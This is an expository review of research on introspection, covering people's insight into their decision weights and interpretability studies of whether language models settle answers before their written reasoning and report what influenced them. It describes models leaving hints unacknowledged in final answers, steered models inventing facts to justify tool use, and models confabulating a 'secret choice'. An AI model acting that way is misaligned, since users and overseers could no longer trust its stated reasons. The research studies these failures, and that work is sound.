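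The tables named every attribute, whereas a person looking round a real flat forms an impression from many things she could not list. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (2026), which concerns people's ratings of AI responses, distinguishes between reporting a quality one perceived and identifying the cues that made one perceive it. Someone can be right that she chose a response because it seemed helpful without knowing what made it seem so. Likewise, Nora may know that she chose the canal flat because it felt bright, but not that the white walls contributed a lot to that impression. A table that lists "kitchen quality: good" gives the quality directly, so there are no cues behind it for her to miss.

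Morris, Perlmutter and colleagues (2025), in *Are people aware of biases in their judgment and decision-making?*, studied influences closer to the hidden ones that interested Nisbett and Wilson. They gave 727 people tasks designed to produce 11 well-known biases, such as the anchoring effect, in which people's estimates move towards a number they have just seen. The participants then reported whether and how each bias had affected them. Their reports correlated with the actual effects at between 0.3 and 0.45, and many individuals were almost perfectly accurate. People therefore seem to be somewhat aware of influences that they would not count among their reasons, but much less aware than they were of the attributes in a table.

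### Why earlier studies found poor insight

Psychologists began comparing stated and fitted weights decades before these studies, and mostly concluded that people know little about their own judgements. *Unconscious influences on decision making* (Newell and Shanks, 2014) reviews this work. In a 1972 study by Paul Slovic and colleagues, 13 professional stockbrokers evaluated shares using eight pieces of information, and their stated and fitted weights had a correlation of only 0.34. People in such studies tended to overstate the importance of minor factors and understate that of major ones.

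The earlier researchers usually assumed that everyone added up weighted scores. Suppose a tenant rejects any flat costing more than £1,200 a month and takes the brightest of the rest. She describes this rule accurately and says the rent was crucial. If only a few of the flats in the experiment cost more than £1,200, a model that adds up weighted scores will give rent a low weight, and her correct report will look like a mistake. In the studies by Morris and colleagues, only 40 per cent of people used the full calculation, so a model that assumed it would have misdescribed the majority. Their own six methods also leave out the tenant's rule, and they regard their accuracy figures as minimum estimates for reasons like this.

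The psychologist Tim Rakow gives an example in a commentary published with Newell and Shanks's article. He and his colleagues had a formula that used seven pieces of information to predict whether a university would offer an applicant a place. When they analysed the formula's predictions the way researchers usually analyse people's judgements, only five of the seven appeared to matter. A person who had followed the formula exactly and reported using all seven pieces would have seemed to exaggerate how much information she used.

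Other features of the older studies may have lowered the scores. Newell and Shanks describe a doctor who treats high blood pressure and excess weight as interchangeable signs, because real patients often have both. In studies with invented patients, researchers usually separate the two so they can measure each one's effect. If the doctor relies sometimes on one and sometimes on the other, the analysis will give each a moderate weight, although she rightly says that both are very important to her. A doctor asked how important cholesterol is might also answer about its medical importance rather than its influence on her own prescribing.

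People often did better when they only had to recognise their weights. In a study by Clare Harries and colleagues, doctors decided whether to prescribe drugs for 130 imaginary patients. Ten months later, each doctor saw 12 bar charts of fitted weights, including their own, and picked the three that seemed closest to how they had decided. Their picks included their own chart 48 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. This suggests that they knew more about their weights than the earlier correlations implied.

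Better methods have not fully removed the problem. In *Parental rights or parental wrongs*, Cash and Oppenheimer (2024) asked people to choose between imaginary high schools described by attributes such as graduation rate and test results. Across four studies, the average correlation between the weights people stated and the weights fitted to their choices was between 0.34 and 0.54. Applying the stated weights would have changed 16 to 21 per cent of choices. Parents of teenagers did no better than a general sample.

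Cash and Oppenheimer simulated people who applied their stated weights exactly, to see what perfect self-knowledge would look like. The correlation between these simulated people's stated weights and the weights inferred from their choices averaged only 0.77 to 0.79, because 14 choices per person are not enough to recover the weights precisely. The real participants' average was well below this. But the simulated people all chose by adding up weighted scores, so the comparison does not account for real people who used a shortcut.

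The two teams' correlations also measure different things. Morris and colleagues calculated one for each person across the nine attributes, which shows whether she knows which attributes mattered more to her. Cash and Oppenheimer calculated one for each attribute across all the people, which shows whether those who say they cared more than others about graduation rates, for example, really did. Suppose everybody cares far more about graduation rates than about anything else, and says so. Each person's correlation will be high, even if nobody can tell whether she cares slightly more or less than her neighbour. This may account for some of the difference between 0.80 and 0.52, and the different subjects and numbers of choices may account for some as well.

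The tendency to report too many factors reappeared in *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), where the people who gave the most consistent answers used very few features of the cases they judged but described more features than that as relevant.

### What counts as a fair test

Newell and Shanks argue that a test can show that someone is unaware of an influence only if it meets four criteria:

- *Reliability:* nothing should affect people's reports that does not also affect the behaviour, such as a wish to look good.
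- *Relevance:* researchers should ask about the information that people actually used.
- *Immediacy:* they should ask during the decision or as soon as possible afterwards.
- *Sensitivity:* they should make it as easy as possible for people to retrieve what they know, for example by showing them the same cues again.

Relevance is the least obvious of these. Suppose a woman orders spinach because she believes it is healthy, and believes this because her mother told her so years ago. If she has forgotten what her mother said, she is unaware of something that led to her choice. But she still knows her operative reason for ordering spinach, even though she doesn't know where that reason came from.

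Newell and Shanks apply this to the four identical pairs of stockings. If shoppers compared each pair with the one before and preferred the newer one whenever it seemed no worse, many would choose the last pair. Position would then affect their choice only by setting the order of the comparisons. But nobody asked the shoppers whether they had compared the stockings this way.

*Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (2026) reports that urgency had almost no effect on when people wanted help from AI, while the effort involved had a strong effect. People mentioned urgency in 20 per cent of the explanations they gave straight after a choice, but in 66 per cent of their reflections at the end. Some increase is to be expected, because one reflection covers many choices and usually mentions several factors. Still, the later reflections gave a less accurate picture of what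 had mattered than the immediate explanations did.

Newell and Shanks reviewed several areas of research and concluded that there was little convincing evidence of unconscious influences on decisions. One claim they examined was that people make better complex decisions when they stop thinking about them. In a 2006 experiment, 60 per cent of people chose the best car after a few minutes of distraction, compared with 25 per cent after a few minutes of careful thought. But careful thought could have made choices worse without distraction improving them. To show that unconscious thinking helps, experiments must also find that distracted people do better than people who choose immediately, and they have rarely found both results.

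In one of the many replies published with the article, Shlomi Sher and Piotr Winkielman accepted much of its criticism of methods. They pointed out that researchers who hope to find unconscious influences have an incentive to measure awareness badly. But they thought the article understated the case for such influences. If the processes that produce reports are only one part of the mind, we should expect some influences on behaviour never to reach them, however good the questions are.

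Max Velmans objected that people are often aware of the result of a process without being aware of the process. For example, someone silently reading "they refuse to take the refuse" stresses the two uses of "refuse" differently in her head, so her mind must have worked out which is the verb before she heard either. Newell and Shanks can accept this because their definition of a decision excludes such processing. That makes their conclusion easier to defend, but also narrower. It concerns the information on which people base their choices and doesn't settle how much of the process of choosing people can observe.

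The philosopher Louise Antony pointed out that many well-known experiments ask people to explain choices for which they had no good reason, such as picking one of several identical products. She suggested that people may invent reasons in such cases but still report their real reasons accurately when they have them. The results for homes and films fit her suggestion, because those participants were choosing between options that really differed.

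A person may also know something she cannot put into words. *On Unconscious Influences (Part 1)* (2017) suggests looking for inconsistent choices instead of relying on reports. For example, an employer who wants to treat men and women equally might have no preference between two CVs that are identical except for the applicant's sex. But when one applicant has a doctorate and the other a business degree, she prefers whichever is the man. She can correct for the bias only when nothing else could explain a preference, which suggests that she cannot tell how much of her preference is due to the applicant's sex.

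### Paying attention to one's own mind

Morris (2025), in *Invisible Gorillas in the Mind*, proposes that whether people can introspect on a mental process often depends on attention, whereas both sides of this debate tend to treat a process as either open to introspection or closed to it. The title refers to an experiment in which people busy with a visual task failed to notice a gorilla walking through the scene, though they could easily have seen it if they had attended to it. Morris suggests that people overlook many of their own mental processes for the same reason, and calls this *internal inattentional blindness*.

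If he is right, a shopper in Nisbett and Wilson's study might have noticed how she was comparing the stockings if she had attended to it. He does not expect attention to reveal everything. Someone estimating how common murders are might notice that she is judging by how easily examples come to mind, but not how she retrieves them from memory.

The evidence that attention can make people aware of mental processes they used to miss is so far indirect. Therapists and meditation teachers commonly report that people become aware of thoughts they used to miss, but those people could be mistaken. In experiments by Adam Hahn and colleagues, people who attended to their spontaneous reactions to social groups could predict their results on a test that infers attitudes from reaction times. The guided interviews by Petitmengin and colleagues helped people notice when someone had swapped their chosen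 photograph. Neither finding shows that attention gave people access to a process they had been unaware of, since they might have become better at inferring or remembering it.

Morris expects that telling people to look inward will not be enough. The mental events are faint and last a fraction of a second, and people have to notice them while also making the choice. People also tend to slip from describing what happened into justifying it. He therefore suggests training people, for example through meditation or guided interviews, and then checking whether their stated weights move closer to their fitted ones.

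Such training might only make people better at interpreting themselves. To test this, Morris proposes training observers as well. If the training taught a general skill of inferring why people choose as they do, observers should improve at explaining other people's choices about as much as choosers improve at explaining their own. If the choosers improved more, that would suggest they had learned to notice something observers cannot see, though what they noticed might still be inner speech or a bodily reaction rather than the weighing itself.

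## Do language models settle on an answer before they write out their reasoning?

If Nora chose a flat on Thursday, a list of pros and cons she wrote on Saturday cannot have helped her choose it, however sensible the list is. Many language models now write several paragraphs of reasoning before they answer. A model may work out its answer as it writes, or it may have already settled on one, as Nora did, and write a justification for it.

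Researchers can test this more directly in a model than in a person, because they can record all of the model's internal activity, alter it, and rerun the model from the same point.

### Reading and altering a model's activity

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes how this works. The text so far determines the model's internal state, which determines a score for every possible next token. The program then either takes the token with the highest score or draws one at random, favouring high scores. It adds the new token to the text and repeats the process. The model writes its reasoning in the same way, and each token of reasoning becomes input for the tokens that follow, which is how the reasoning can affect the answer.

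The model turns the text into scores through a few dozen layers of calculation. At every token, each layer produces a list of numbers, often several thousand, called *activations*. The numbers come without labels, so researchers have to find out what they represent.

Suppose a model answers yes-or-no questions, and researchers want to know whether its activations just before the reasoning reveal the coming answer. They record the activations at that point for several hundred questions and sort them by the answer the model eventually gave. The simplest *probe*, or classifier for reading such information, is the difference between the two averages:

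w = μ_yes − μ_no

Here μ_yes is the average list of activations before "yes" answers, and μ_no is the average before "no" answers. For a new question with activations x, the probe's score is

s = (x · w) / (|x| |w|)

The top of the fraction multiplies each number in x by the matching number in w and adds up the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the vectors x and w, so s depends only on how closely x points in the same direction as w. A high s predicts "yes".

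With two activations, the averages might be (3, 1) before "yes" and (1, 2) before "no". Subtracting the second from the first gives w = (2, −1). A new question with activations (4, 1) has a cosine similarity of 0.76 with w, and one with activations (1, 3) has a similarity of −0.14, so the model is more likely to answer "yes" to the first question.

Researchers often grade a probe with the same ranking score that was used to grade the program in the slideshow experiment. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

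*Steering* uses the same direction to alter the activations while the model is running:

x′ = x + αw

The number α sets the strength of the steering. With α = 2, steering turns (1, 3) into (5, 1), which scores 0.79. If the model now answers "yes" where it would have answered "no", the direction has some influence on its answers. A probe alone cannot show this, because activations can contain information that the model never uses.

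### Choosing whether to use a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied both methods to a simple choice. Many chatbots can use outside programs, or tools, such as a weather service, and must decide whether a request needs one. They gave two small reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, requests with lists of available tools from two standard test sets, When2Call and BFCL.

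Just before the first token of reasoning, the probes scored above 0.9 for both models on both test sets. About 5 per cent of the way into the reasoning, the score dropped, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The early readings agreed with those at the end more than 80 per cent of the time.

The researchers then steered the models towards or away from using a tool. Their summary gives the share of choices that flipped as 7 to 79 per cent. These are the rates at the strongest setting, with 100 cases for each figure:

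| | Stopped using a tool | Started using a tool |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Steering along a direction from an unrelated true-or-false task flipped no answers, so merely disturbing the activations does not explain the effect.

In one case, a user asked Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. Without steering, the model reasoned that it could not play the song and told the user so. With steering, it noted the same problem but then reasoned that the volume tool must be the one to use, and it set the volume to 100.

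Two other language models judged how steering had changed the reasoning. They agreed on 58 of the cases in which steering made Qwen3-4B use a tool on When2Call. In 53 of these, they found that Qwen3-4B had invented facts or user wishes to support the choice, and in the other five that it had mentioned an obstacle and then dismissed it. When steered away from tools, the model hedged at length more often than it invented facts.

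These results do not show that the models had decided before they began reasoning. The request and the list of tools often make it obvious whether any tool fits, so a probe could predict the choice from that alone. In up to a fifth of cases, the early reading also differed from the later one, which is more consistent with a leaning than a commitment.

The steering also continued while the models wrote, so the invented facts may have been part of how it changed the choice, rather than excuses for a choice already made. The experiment shows that the direction influences tool use, but not that its influence was complete before the reasoning began.

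### Answers that the model could still give up

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) used the difference between averages to look for "pre-committed" answers. They gave five small models four kinds of yes-or-no question. One kind asked whether a sentence contained an anachronism, such as a soldier at Iwo Jima talking into his iPhone. The others concerned acceptable behaviour, sport and simple logic.

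They also took questions that a model had answered correctly and either replaced its reasoning with an ellipsis or had another model, GPT-5, edit the reasoning slightly so that it implied the opposite answer. The table gives the range across the five models.

| Question type | Probe score before reasoning | Answers that changed with an ellipsis | Answers that changed with misleading reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
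| Anachronisms | 0.99–1.00 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Behaviour | 0.99–1.00 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sport | 0.81–0.96 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logic | 0.69–0.88 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

The probes did worst on logic, where reasoning generally improved the models' accuracy most. This suggests that the models detected anachronisms almost at once but often worked out logical conclusions as they wrote.

The ellipsis test shows that a model can do without its reasoning, but not that it settles on an answer before the reasoning starts. A model given an ellipsis still has to produce an answer, and it may work one out at that point. On the logic questions, for example, few answers changed when the reasoning was removed, although the probes had found only a weak sign of the answer beforehand. Cox and colleagues nevertheless treat the ellipsis results as direct evidence that the answer exists before the reasoning.

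Misleading reasoning changed more than half of the answers about anachronisms, though the probes had predicted the original answers almost perfectly. Cox and colleagues describe such answers as held "defeasibly", meaning that contrary reasoning can override them. Because the answers were still open to revision, they were not commitments by the definition used here, even if finding an opposing argument in its own words gives the model an unusually strong reason to reopen the question.

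Steering along the probe's direction flipped answers more often than steering by the same amount along random directions, especially in the larger models. Steering along random directions still sometimes flipped about half the answers, probably because a badly disrupted model answers at random.

The steered models made two kinds of error. Some made up a premise. One wrote that the footballer Lionel Messi plays basketball, and concluded that a sentence about him shooting a free throw was plausible. Others reasoned correctly and ignored the result. One wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then rejected the statement that limes were the cheapest. In the second kind of error, the written reasoning cannot have led to the answer. But the researchers were still steering the model when it wrote its answer, and they acknowledge that this may have pushed it towards "no".

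The results were much weaker with GPT-OSS 20B, which its developer had trained to reason at length. The early probes did well only on anachronisms, and steering barely changed any answers. Such models may depend more on what they write.

A model's activations before it writes any reasoning can also predict how it will respond to pressure. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that an expert favours one option. Probes that read these early activations predicted whether the hint would change the answer about as well as another model that read the complete reasoning. The probes may be detecting the model's susceptibility to hints rather than an answer already chosen, much as Nora's sister might predict that Nora will give in to a persuasive agent she hasn't met.

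The same study shows why a probe's failure is hard to interpret. At the beginning and end of the reasoning, the researchers could read which option the hint favoured, but in the middle they hardly could. The hint was still in the text, so the model could return to it. A dip like the one in the tool experiment therefore does not prove that a model has lost its early answer or begun to doubt it.

### A decision that appears late

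*Why2Speak* (Mendi and Bent, 2026) uses a task in which the model's choice is harder to predict from the prompt. The model, Qwen3-8B, reads part of a group conversation and chooses whether to speak or stay silent. For example, it might speak up to correct a wrong date. The researchers also trained a simple program to predict the model's choice from the words of the conversation alone.

| What the prediction used | Score |
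|---|---|
| Words of the conversation | 0.631 |
| Activations before the reasoning | 0.664 |
| Activations a quarter to three-quarters of the way through | 0.64–0.68 |
| Activations at the end of the reasoning | 0.976 |

A score of 0.664 means that, given one case in which the model goes on to speak and one in which it stays silent, the probe ranks them correctly about two times in three. The program given only the words did almost as well, with a difference within the margin of error. The early activations therefore added little information about the choice beyond what was already in the conversation.

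A failure to find an early decision is more convincing if the method can find one when it exists. Mendi and Bent also trained a version of the model to choose without reasoning. At the same point in the text, a probe predicted this version's choice with a score of 0.997, compared with 0.621 for a prediction from the words alone.

The reasoning version did have some relevant information early on. Before the model began to write, a probe could identify about half the time which of five kinds of problem the conversation contained, such as a factual error or a missing definition. Guessing would be right a fifth of the time. The model may have recognised the problem first and decided only later whether to speak.

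The probe's high score at the end is hard to interpret because the model's input by then includes its own reasoning. If the model has just written that it ought to correct the date, the probe may simply be detecting that statement. Mendi and Bent warn against reading too much into probes at this point. Their main analysis used shortened conversations, and with complete ones they found a modest early signal beyond what was in the text. The results are evidence against an early decision in this task, but they do not show exactly when the model decides.

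### Cutting the reasoning short

In their rat experiment, Luo and colleagues dated a commitment by finding when new clicks stopped affecting the choice. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) used a similar method on language models in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*. They cut off a model's reasoning after each sentence in turn, made it answer immediately, and measured its confidence in that answer.

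Confidence usually jumped within a single sentence. For one model on a set of mathematics problems, the largest jump was typically more than four times the next largest. Gemma 4 26B often reached this point after 13 to 23 per cent of its reasoning, and GPT-OSS 20B after 43 to 68 per cent. The models kept writing, often expressing doubt and saying they would check again, but their answers hardly changed.

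To test whether the later text mattered, the researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS 20B's reasoning on hard mathematics problems. The model kept its answer 61 per cent of the time when they changed a fifth of the numbers before the jump, and 95 per cent of the time when they changed a fifth of those after it. When they changed half of the numbers, it kept its answer 27 and 72 per cent of the time, respectively.

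The comparison is not quite fair, because the researchers removed the later text when they altered the earlier part, so the model had no chance to detect the errors. Heavy alterations after the jump still changed more than a quarter of the answers, so the later text still had some effect, but the model's answer had become much harder to change. The model could also produce all the signs of deliberation when deliberation made little difference, like Nora comparing rents on Saturday.

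Scalena and colleagues found that when reasoning contributes to a model's answer, it often stops contributing well before it ends. They left out questions that a model answered correctly without reasoning, so their results cannot show how often models settle on an answer before writing anything.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, proposed a measure that needs neither a probe nor a forced answer. At each token, they calculated how probable the model made each possible answer:

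δ = ln P(yes) − ln P(no)

They counted a model as committed from the first point at which δ favoured its eventual answer by at least 2 (a probability of 88 per cent) and did not switch back before the answer appeared. In short tasks, such as working out whether the sum of four numbers is even, Qwen3-4B reached this point 17 to 31 tokens before its answer on average. It also settled early on some wrong answers, so the measure tracks the model's eventual answer, whether or not it is correct.

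This definition relies on hindsight, because researchers can tell that a preference never switched back only after the answer appears. Even a stable preference might have switched if the model had met a good objection. Zhang and colleagues tried to change answers by steering, and could shift δ but not reliably control what the model wrote.

### The final answer or the next word?

Probes can also mislead because a model's activations contain information about the words it is about to write. Suppose a model is working out which of five people owns a key. It is about to write "It could be Anna", but will later conclude that the owner is Ben. A probe that finds "Anna" in the activations has correctly identified the next name, but it would be wrong to infer that the model has decided on Anna.

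Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, separated the candidate answer a model mentions next from its final answer by training a probe to predict each. They applied both probes just before Qwen3.5-4B first mentioned a wrong candidate, in puzzles that it went on to solve correctly. The probe for the next candidate was right 96.6 per cent of the time. The probe for the final answer was right 22.1 per cent of the time, little better than the 18.6 per cent expected from guessing. These figures are percentages of correct predictions, so they are not comparable with the ranking scores above.

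The probe could identify the final answer mostly when the model was about to write it. It was right 18 per cent of the time sixteen tokens before the answer first appeared in the conclusion, and 86 per cent one token before.

In a further test, the researchers replaced the activations just before one candidate's name with those from just before another's. The model then wrote the second candidate's name in 70 per cent of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5 per cent, compared with 0.3 per cent when they left the activations alone. The information the probe detected most clearly therefore controlled the next name but had almost no visible effect on the final answer.

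The final answer may be present in the activations even when a probe detects it only weakly. Han and colleagues added an artificial signal of the answer to the activations, and the probe could detect it at a tenth of full strength, but the model might represent its own answer in a different form.

They also found the opposite result in an experiment with Qwen3-8B, multiple-choice questions and a probe that took in all the preceding text. The final answer was much easier to read than the next option. The final-answer probe beat always guessing the most common letter by about 63 percentage points, and the next-option probe beat it by 23. The final answer was readable even before the model had mentioned any option. When the model went on to answer incorrectly, the probe usually predicted the model's answer rather than the correct one. The model, the questions and the type of probe all differed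 between the two experiments, so it is unclear which difference reversed the result.

Other experiments also show that the result depends on exactly what a probe reads. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026), in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, found that the position of the winning option became readable as soon as a model had read the whole list. The letter it would write became readable only later, so a researcher who looked for the letter would date the choice too late. In *Hidden Commitment* (2026), a model had to side with one of two conflicting documents, and its choice was clearest just before it wrote the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) used a second model to answer questions about the first model's activations, but found that the answers depended on how the researchers worded the questions.

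### A secret choice that never took place

A model might settle on an answer too early for its reasoning to matter. Shkolnikov investigated the opposite failure, in which a model reports a choice it had not made.

He gave two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, a list of ten numbered options and told them to "secretly choose one of them" and reply only "DONE". After some more questions, he asked which option they had chosen. The models gave an answer, as if they had been keeping it in mind.

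If we play this game a hundred times with the same text, the model's state after "DONE" is identical every time, because the text determines it. If the model later names option 3 in one game and option 7 in another, the difference comes from the program drawing the answer at random, not from anything in that earlier state.

The state might still have contained the same choice in every game. To check this, Shkolnikov told the models at the start, "Your secret choice for this game is index 8." When he later asked for their choice, they gave option 8 a probability of about 99.9 per cent. Without that sentence, their answers were spread across the ten options. The models could therefore retain and report a secret choice, but they showed no sign of having one when he had only told them to choose.

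He also had the program draw a choice at random and added the result to the text. The models' later answers were consistent with that choice in about 99 per cent of cases, because the text now contained a choice for them to follow.

This explains an earlier finding by Yifan Luo and colleagues, who asked a model about its secret at several points in a game and got different answers. They interpreted this as the model's belief drifting. In Shkolnikov's version, the drift almost disappeared once the text contained an actual choice. Without one, the model had apparently not chosen anything earlier and came up with a new answer each time it was asked.

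When asked why they had picked an option, the models gave reasons that fit whichever option had come up. When given both a choice and a reason at the start, they repeated that reason. A plausible explanation was therefore not evidence that the choice had existed before the question.

No similar proof is possible for people, because nobody begins two games with their brain in exactly the same state. The result also doesn't apply to every model. A model that can write private notes might put "7" in them before replying "DONE". If the notes remained in its input, it would have a choice to report.

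### When a readable answer is a decision

Mele objected that brain activity that predicts a choice may reflect only a bias. The same objection applies to a probe that predicts a model's answer, because the probe may be detecting a feature of the prompt, the next word or a preference that will later change.

Comparing the probe with a program given only the prompt helps address the first possibility, but this comparison can be too strict. Anyone who reads about the soldier and his iPhone can predict that a competent model will find an anachronism, but the model may still have settled on that answer immediately. Testing the probe at points where the model is about to name a different option addresses the second possibility.

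A signal that passes both tests is informative about the coming answer, but it should be called a decision only if the answer has also stopped responding to reasons against it. By this standard, the models that Cox and colleagues studied had usually not decided about anachronisms before they reasoned, because misleading reasoning often changed their answers. They were closer to having decided about acceptable behaviour. The jump that Scalena and colleagues found is a better candidate for commitment, but it comes after the reasoning has begun.

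In most of these experiments, the model at best decides *that* something is true. Using a tool or speaking up is closer to deciding what to do, but the evidence on these choices conflicts. Probes predicted tool use before the model had done any reasoning, but their predictions of whether a model would speak were little better than those based on the text.

In the studies of tools and yes-or-no questions, the steering continued throughout the reasoning, so it could have affected the answer at any stage. A more decisive experiment would steer the model only once, before it starts to write. If this determined the answer even when the reasoning that followed contained good arguments against that answer, it would be strong evidence that the model had decided before reasoning.

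## Can language models report what drove their choices?

A model's written reasoning can leave out something that influenced its answer, no matter when the model settled on that answer. Researchers test for this by adding hints to questions, such as the expert's opinion that Mirtaheri and Belkin included in some of theirs. If a hint changes the answer, researchers know it influenced the model and can check whether the model mentions it.

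### Unacknowledged hints

In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues showed that a model's step-by-step explanation can leave out what swayed its answer. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues found the same in models trained to reason at length, which often used a hint without acknowledging it.

*Lie to Me* (2026) extends the test to several families of models and separates the reasoning a model writes first from the answer it then gives the user. In three models the two differed almost completely:

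| | Acknowledged the hint in the reasoning | Acknowledged the hint in the answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Step-3.5-Flash | 97.8% | 3.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |

Someone who read only the answers would almost never have learned about the hint. The models had the information, because they had just written about it.

These rates are rough because they come from a keyword search. A model that writes "the user mentions an expert, but I'll work this out myself" has used a keyword without admitting any influence. Other ways of judging the reasoning also gave different results, with 69.7 per cent of it classed as faithful under one method and 82.6 per cent under another. The gap was widest, at 43 percentage points, for hints that invite the model to agree with the user.

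Such tests show what a model mentions without being asked, which may be less than it could report. They also can't show whether an acknowledgement comes from self-knowledge, because the hint is part of the text and anyone who read the question could guess that it had an effect. A better test needs an influence that appears nowhere in the conversation.

### Weights that nobody stated

In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained language models to have such influences. Their team included Adam Morris, who led the studies of people choosing homes and films, and they adapted the comparison of stated and fitted weights from those studies.

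The researchers invented 100 characters, each with one kind of choice to make. Macbeth chose between flats, for example, and Thor between refrigerators. The options differed on five attributes, and a computer gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100, so Macbeth was as likely to want a small flat with low ceilings as a large one with high ceilings.

The researchers then trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini on 50 choices by each character. The examples contained the options and the character's choice, but not the weights. Each model then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used these to estimate the weights it had learned. The learned weights correlated with the intended ones at 0.84 for GPT-4o and 0.87 for GPT-4o-mini.

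Finally, in separate conversations, the researchers asked the models to imagine being a character, such as Macbeth, choosing between two flats, and to say how heavily they were weighting each attribute without saying which flat they would take. The researchers asked ten times for each character and averaged the answers. The table gives the correlations between the reported weights and the weights the models used.

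| | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Reports by the original models, before any of this training | 0.10 | −0.01 |
| Reports after training on the choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reports after further training on how to report | 0.74 | 0.75 |

The trained models could not have reached 0.54 and 0.50 by common sense, because the weights were random. The original models had only common sense to go on, and their reports were almost unrelated to the learned weights. The trained models also could not have looked back at their choices, since the conversation contained none, or repeated a statement of the weights from their training, since that contained none either.

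Plunkett and colleagues trained the models further by showing them the correct weights for half of the characters, then tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to about 0.75. Morris and colleagues found a similar result for people choosing homes, but they calculated a correlation for each person and averaged them, whereas Plunkett and colleagues pooled the attributes of all the characters into one correlation.

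The effect of training on reports about the old characters carried over to choices for 100 new characters, for whom the models had learned no preferences and had to rely on their own assumptions. The correlations for the new characters rose from 0.46 to 0.71 in GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 in GPT-4o-mini.

It may have taught them how to use the scale. Suppose a model strongly prefers quiet hotels and gives "noise level" a weight of 80, meaning that noise matters a lot. The correct answer is −80, because more noise makes the hotel worse. After seeing enough correct examples, the model would get the sign right without knowing anything more about how it chooses. Common sense could also have helped with the new characters, since the models probably make conventional assumptions about what people want. The researchers did not check how well an outsider could guess these weights.

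### Remembering a preference

Plunkett and colleagues themselves raise a more basic objection. Training on Macbeth's choices may have taught the model both to choose as Macbeth does and to describe Macbeth's preferences correctly. It could then state that Macbeth likes low ceilings as a learned fact, without drawing on the process behind its own choices. Similarly, Nora may have learned over the years that she cares about light, and she might cite it even if something else had moved her on Thursday.

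In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) examined whether a model uses the same information when it chooses and when it reports on its choices. They trained an open model, Qwen3-32B, on the characters' choices and tested it at several points during training. Early on, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended weights, but its reports had a correlation of only 0.25 with the weights it was using. Later in training, these correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although the researchers had never trained the model to report anything. Smaller versions of the model learned to choose about as well but never learned to report accurately, and in two of them the reports ended up negatively correlated with the weights.

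A model can therefore learn to choose by a set of weights well before it can describe them. To find out what changes in between, the researchers made 32 pairs of models. Both models in a pair had learned the preferences of the same new character and chose well, but only one reported its weights accurately. They then estimated how much each part of what a model had learned contributed to choosing and to reporting, and scored the similarity of the two patterns, with 1 meaning identical. The score averaged 0.34 for the accurate reporters and 0.08 for the others.

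In the inaccurate reporters, the layer where the learned information mattered most for choosing came 11 layers after the one where it mattered most for reporting. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that a model can report a preference only if it stores that preference early enough for its existing language mechanisms to put it into words. A further experiment supports this: a 14-billion-parameter model that could not report accurately when the researchers trained all 40 of its layers did much better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

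This is evidence that an accurate report and the choice it describes can have a common source, which makes it less likely that the model has memorised a separate description. But a model could draw on a common source without observing its choice. A cook who knows a recipe by heart uses the same knowledge to make the dish and to tell a friend what goes into it, without needing to watch herself cook. The similarity scores of the two groups also overlapped, so we cannot tell from its score whether a particular model's report is grounded. Atkinson's team point out that a model with accurate reports and a low score might be a "correct confabulator".

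An accurate report may not depend on the thing it describes. In *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection*, Tang, Kim and colleagues (2026) trained models to report simple internal signals, such as how active one artificial neuron had been at a certain word. The reports were accurate on new text. The researchers then overwrote the neuron's activity while the model was running. For many neurons, especially in later layers, the reports did not match the new value. The models had apparently learned to predict the neuron's usual activity from other information, much as a runner can estimate her pulse from her speed without feeling it.

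Tang and colleagues call this *causal bypass*. They largely fixed it by also overwriting the values during training, so that a model had to report the altered value to succeed. After this training, the models also reported unaltered signals slightly better, particularly in kinds of text that were absent from the training data.

### Does a model know itself better than another model does?

Philosophers call it *privileged access* when people can know their own minds in a way that nobody else can. The observer comparison used with people choosing homes and films tests for this. Researchers have run similar tests on language models, with other models as the observers.

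In 2024, Felix Binder and colleagues trained models to predict how they would respond to a prompt without responding to it. Each model predicted its own behaviour better than a different model did, even though the other model had been trained on examples of that behaviour. The model predicting itself must have used something that was not in the examples.

The model may have worked out its response internally and then reported on the result, as Binder's team acknowledge. Nora could do something similar if her sister asked whether she would take a cheaper flat with less light. She could imagine the offer, find herself turning it down and answer "no". Her sister can't use this method, but it would tell Nora only what she would choose, not why.

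Other comparisons have found that models have no advantage in describing their own judgements. In a 2025 study of what models know about language, Siyuan Song, Jennifer Hu and Kyle Mahowald found that a model's apparent advantage was largely due to similarity between models, since a closely related model would describe the same judgements about as well.

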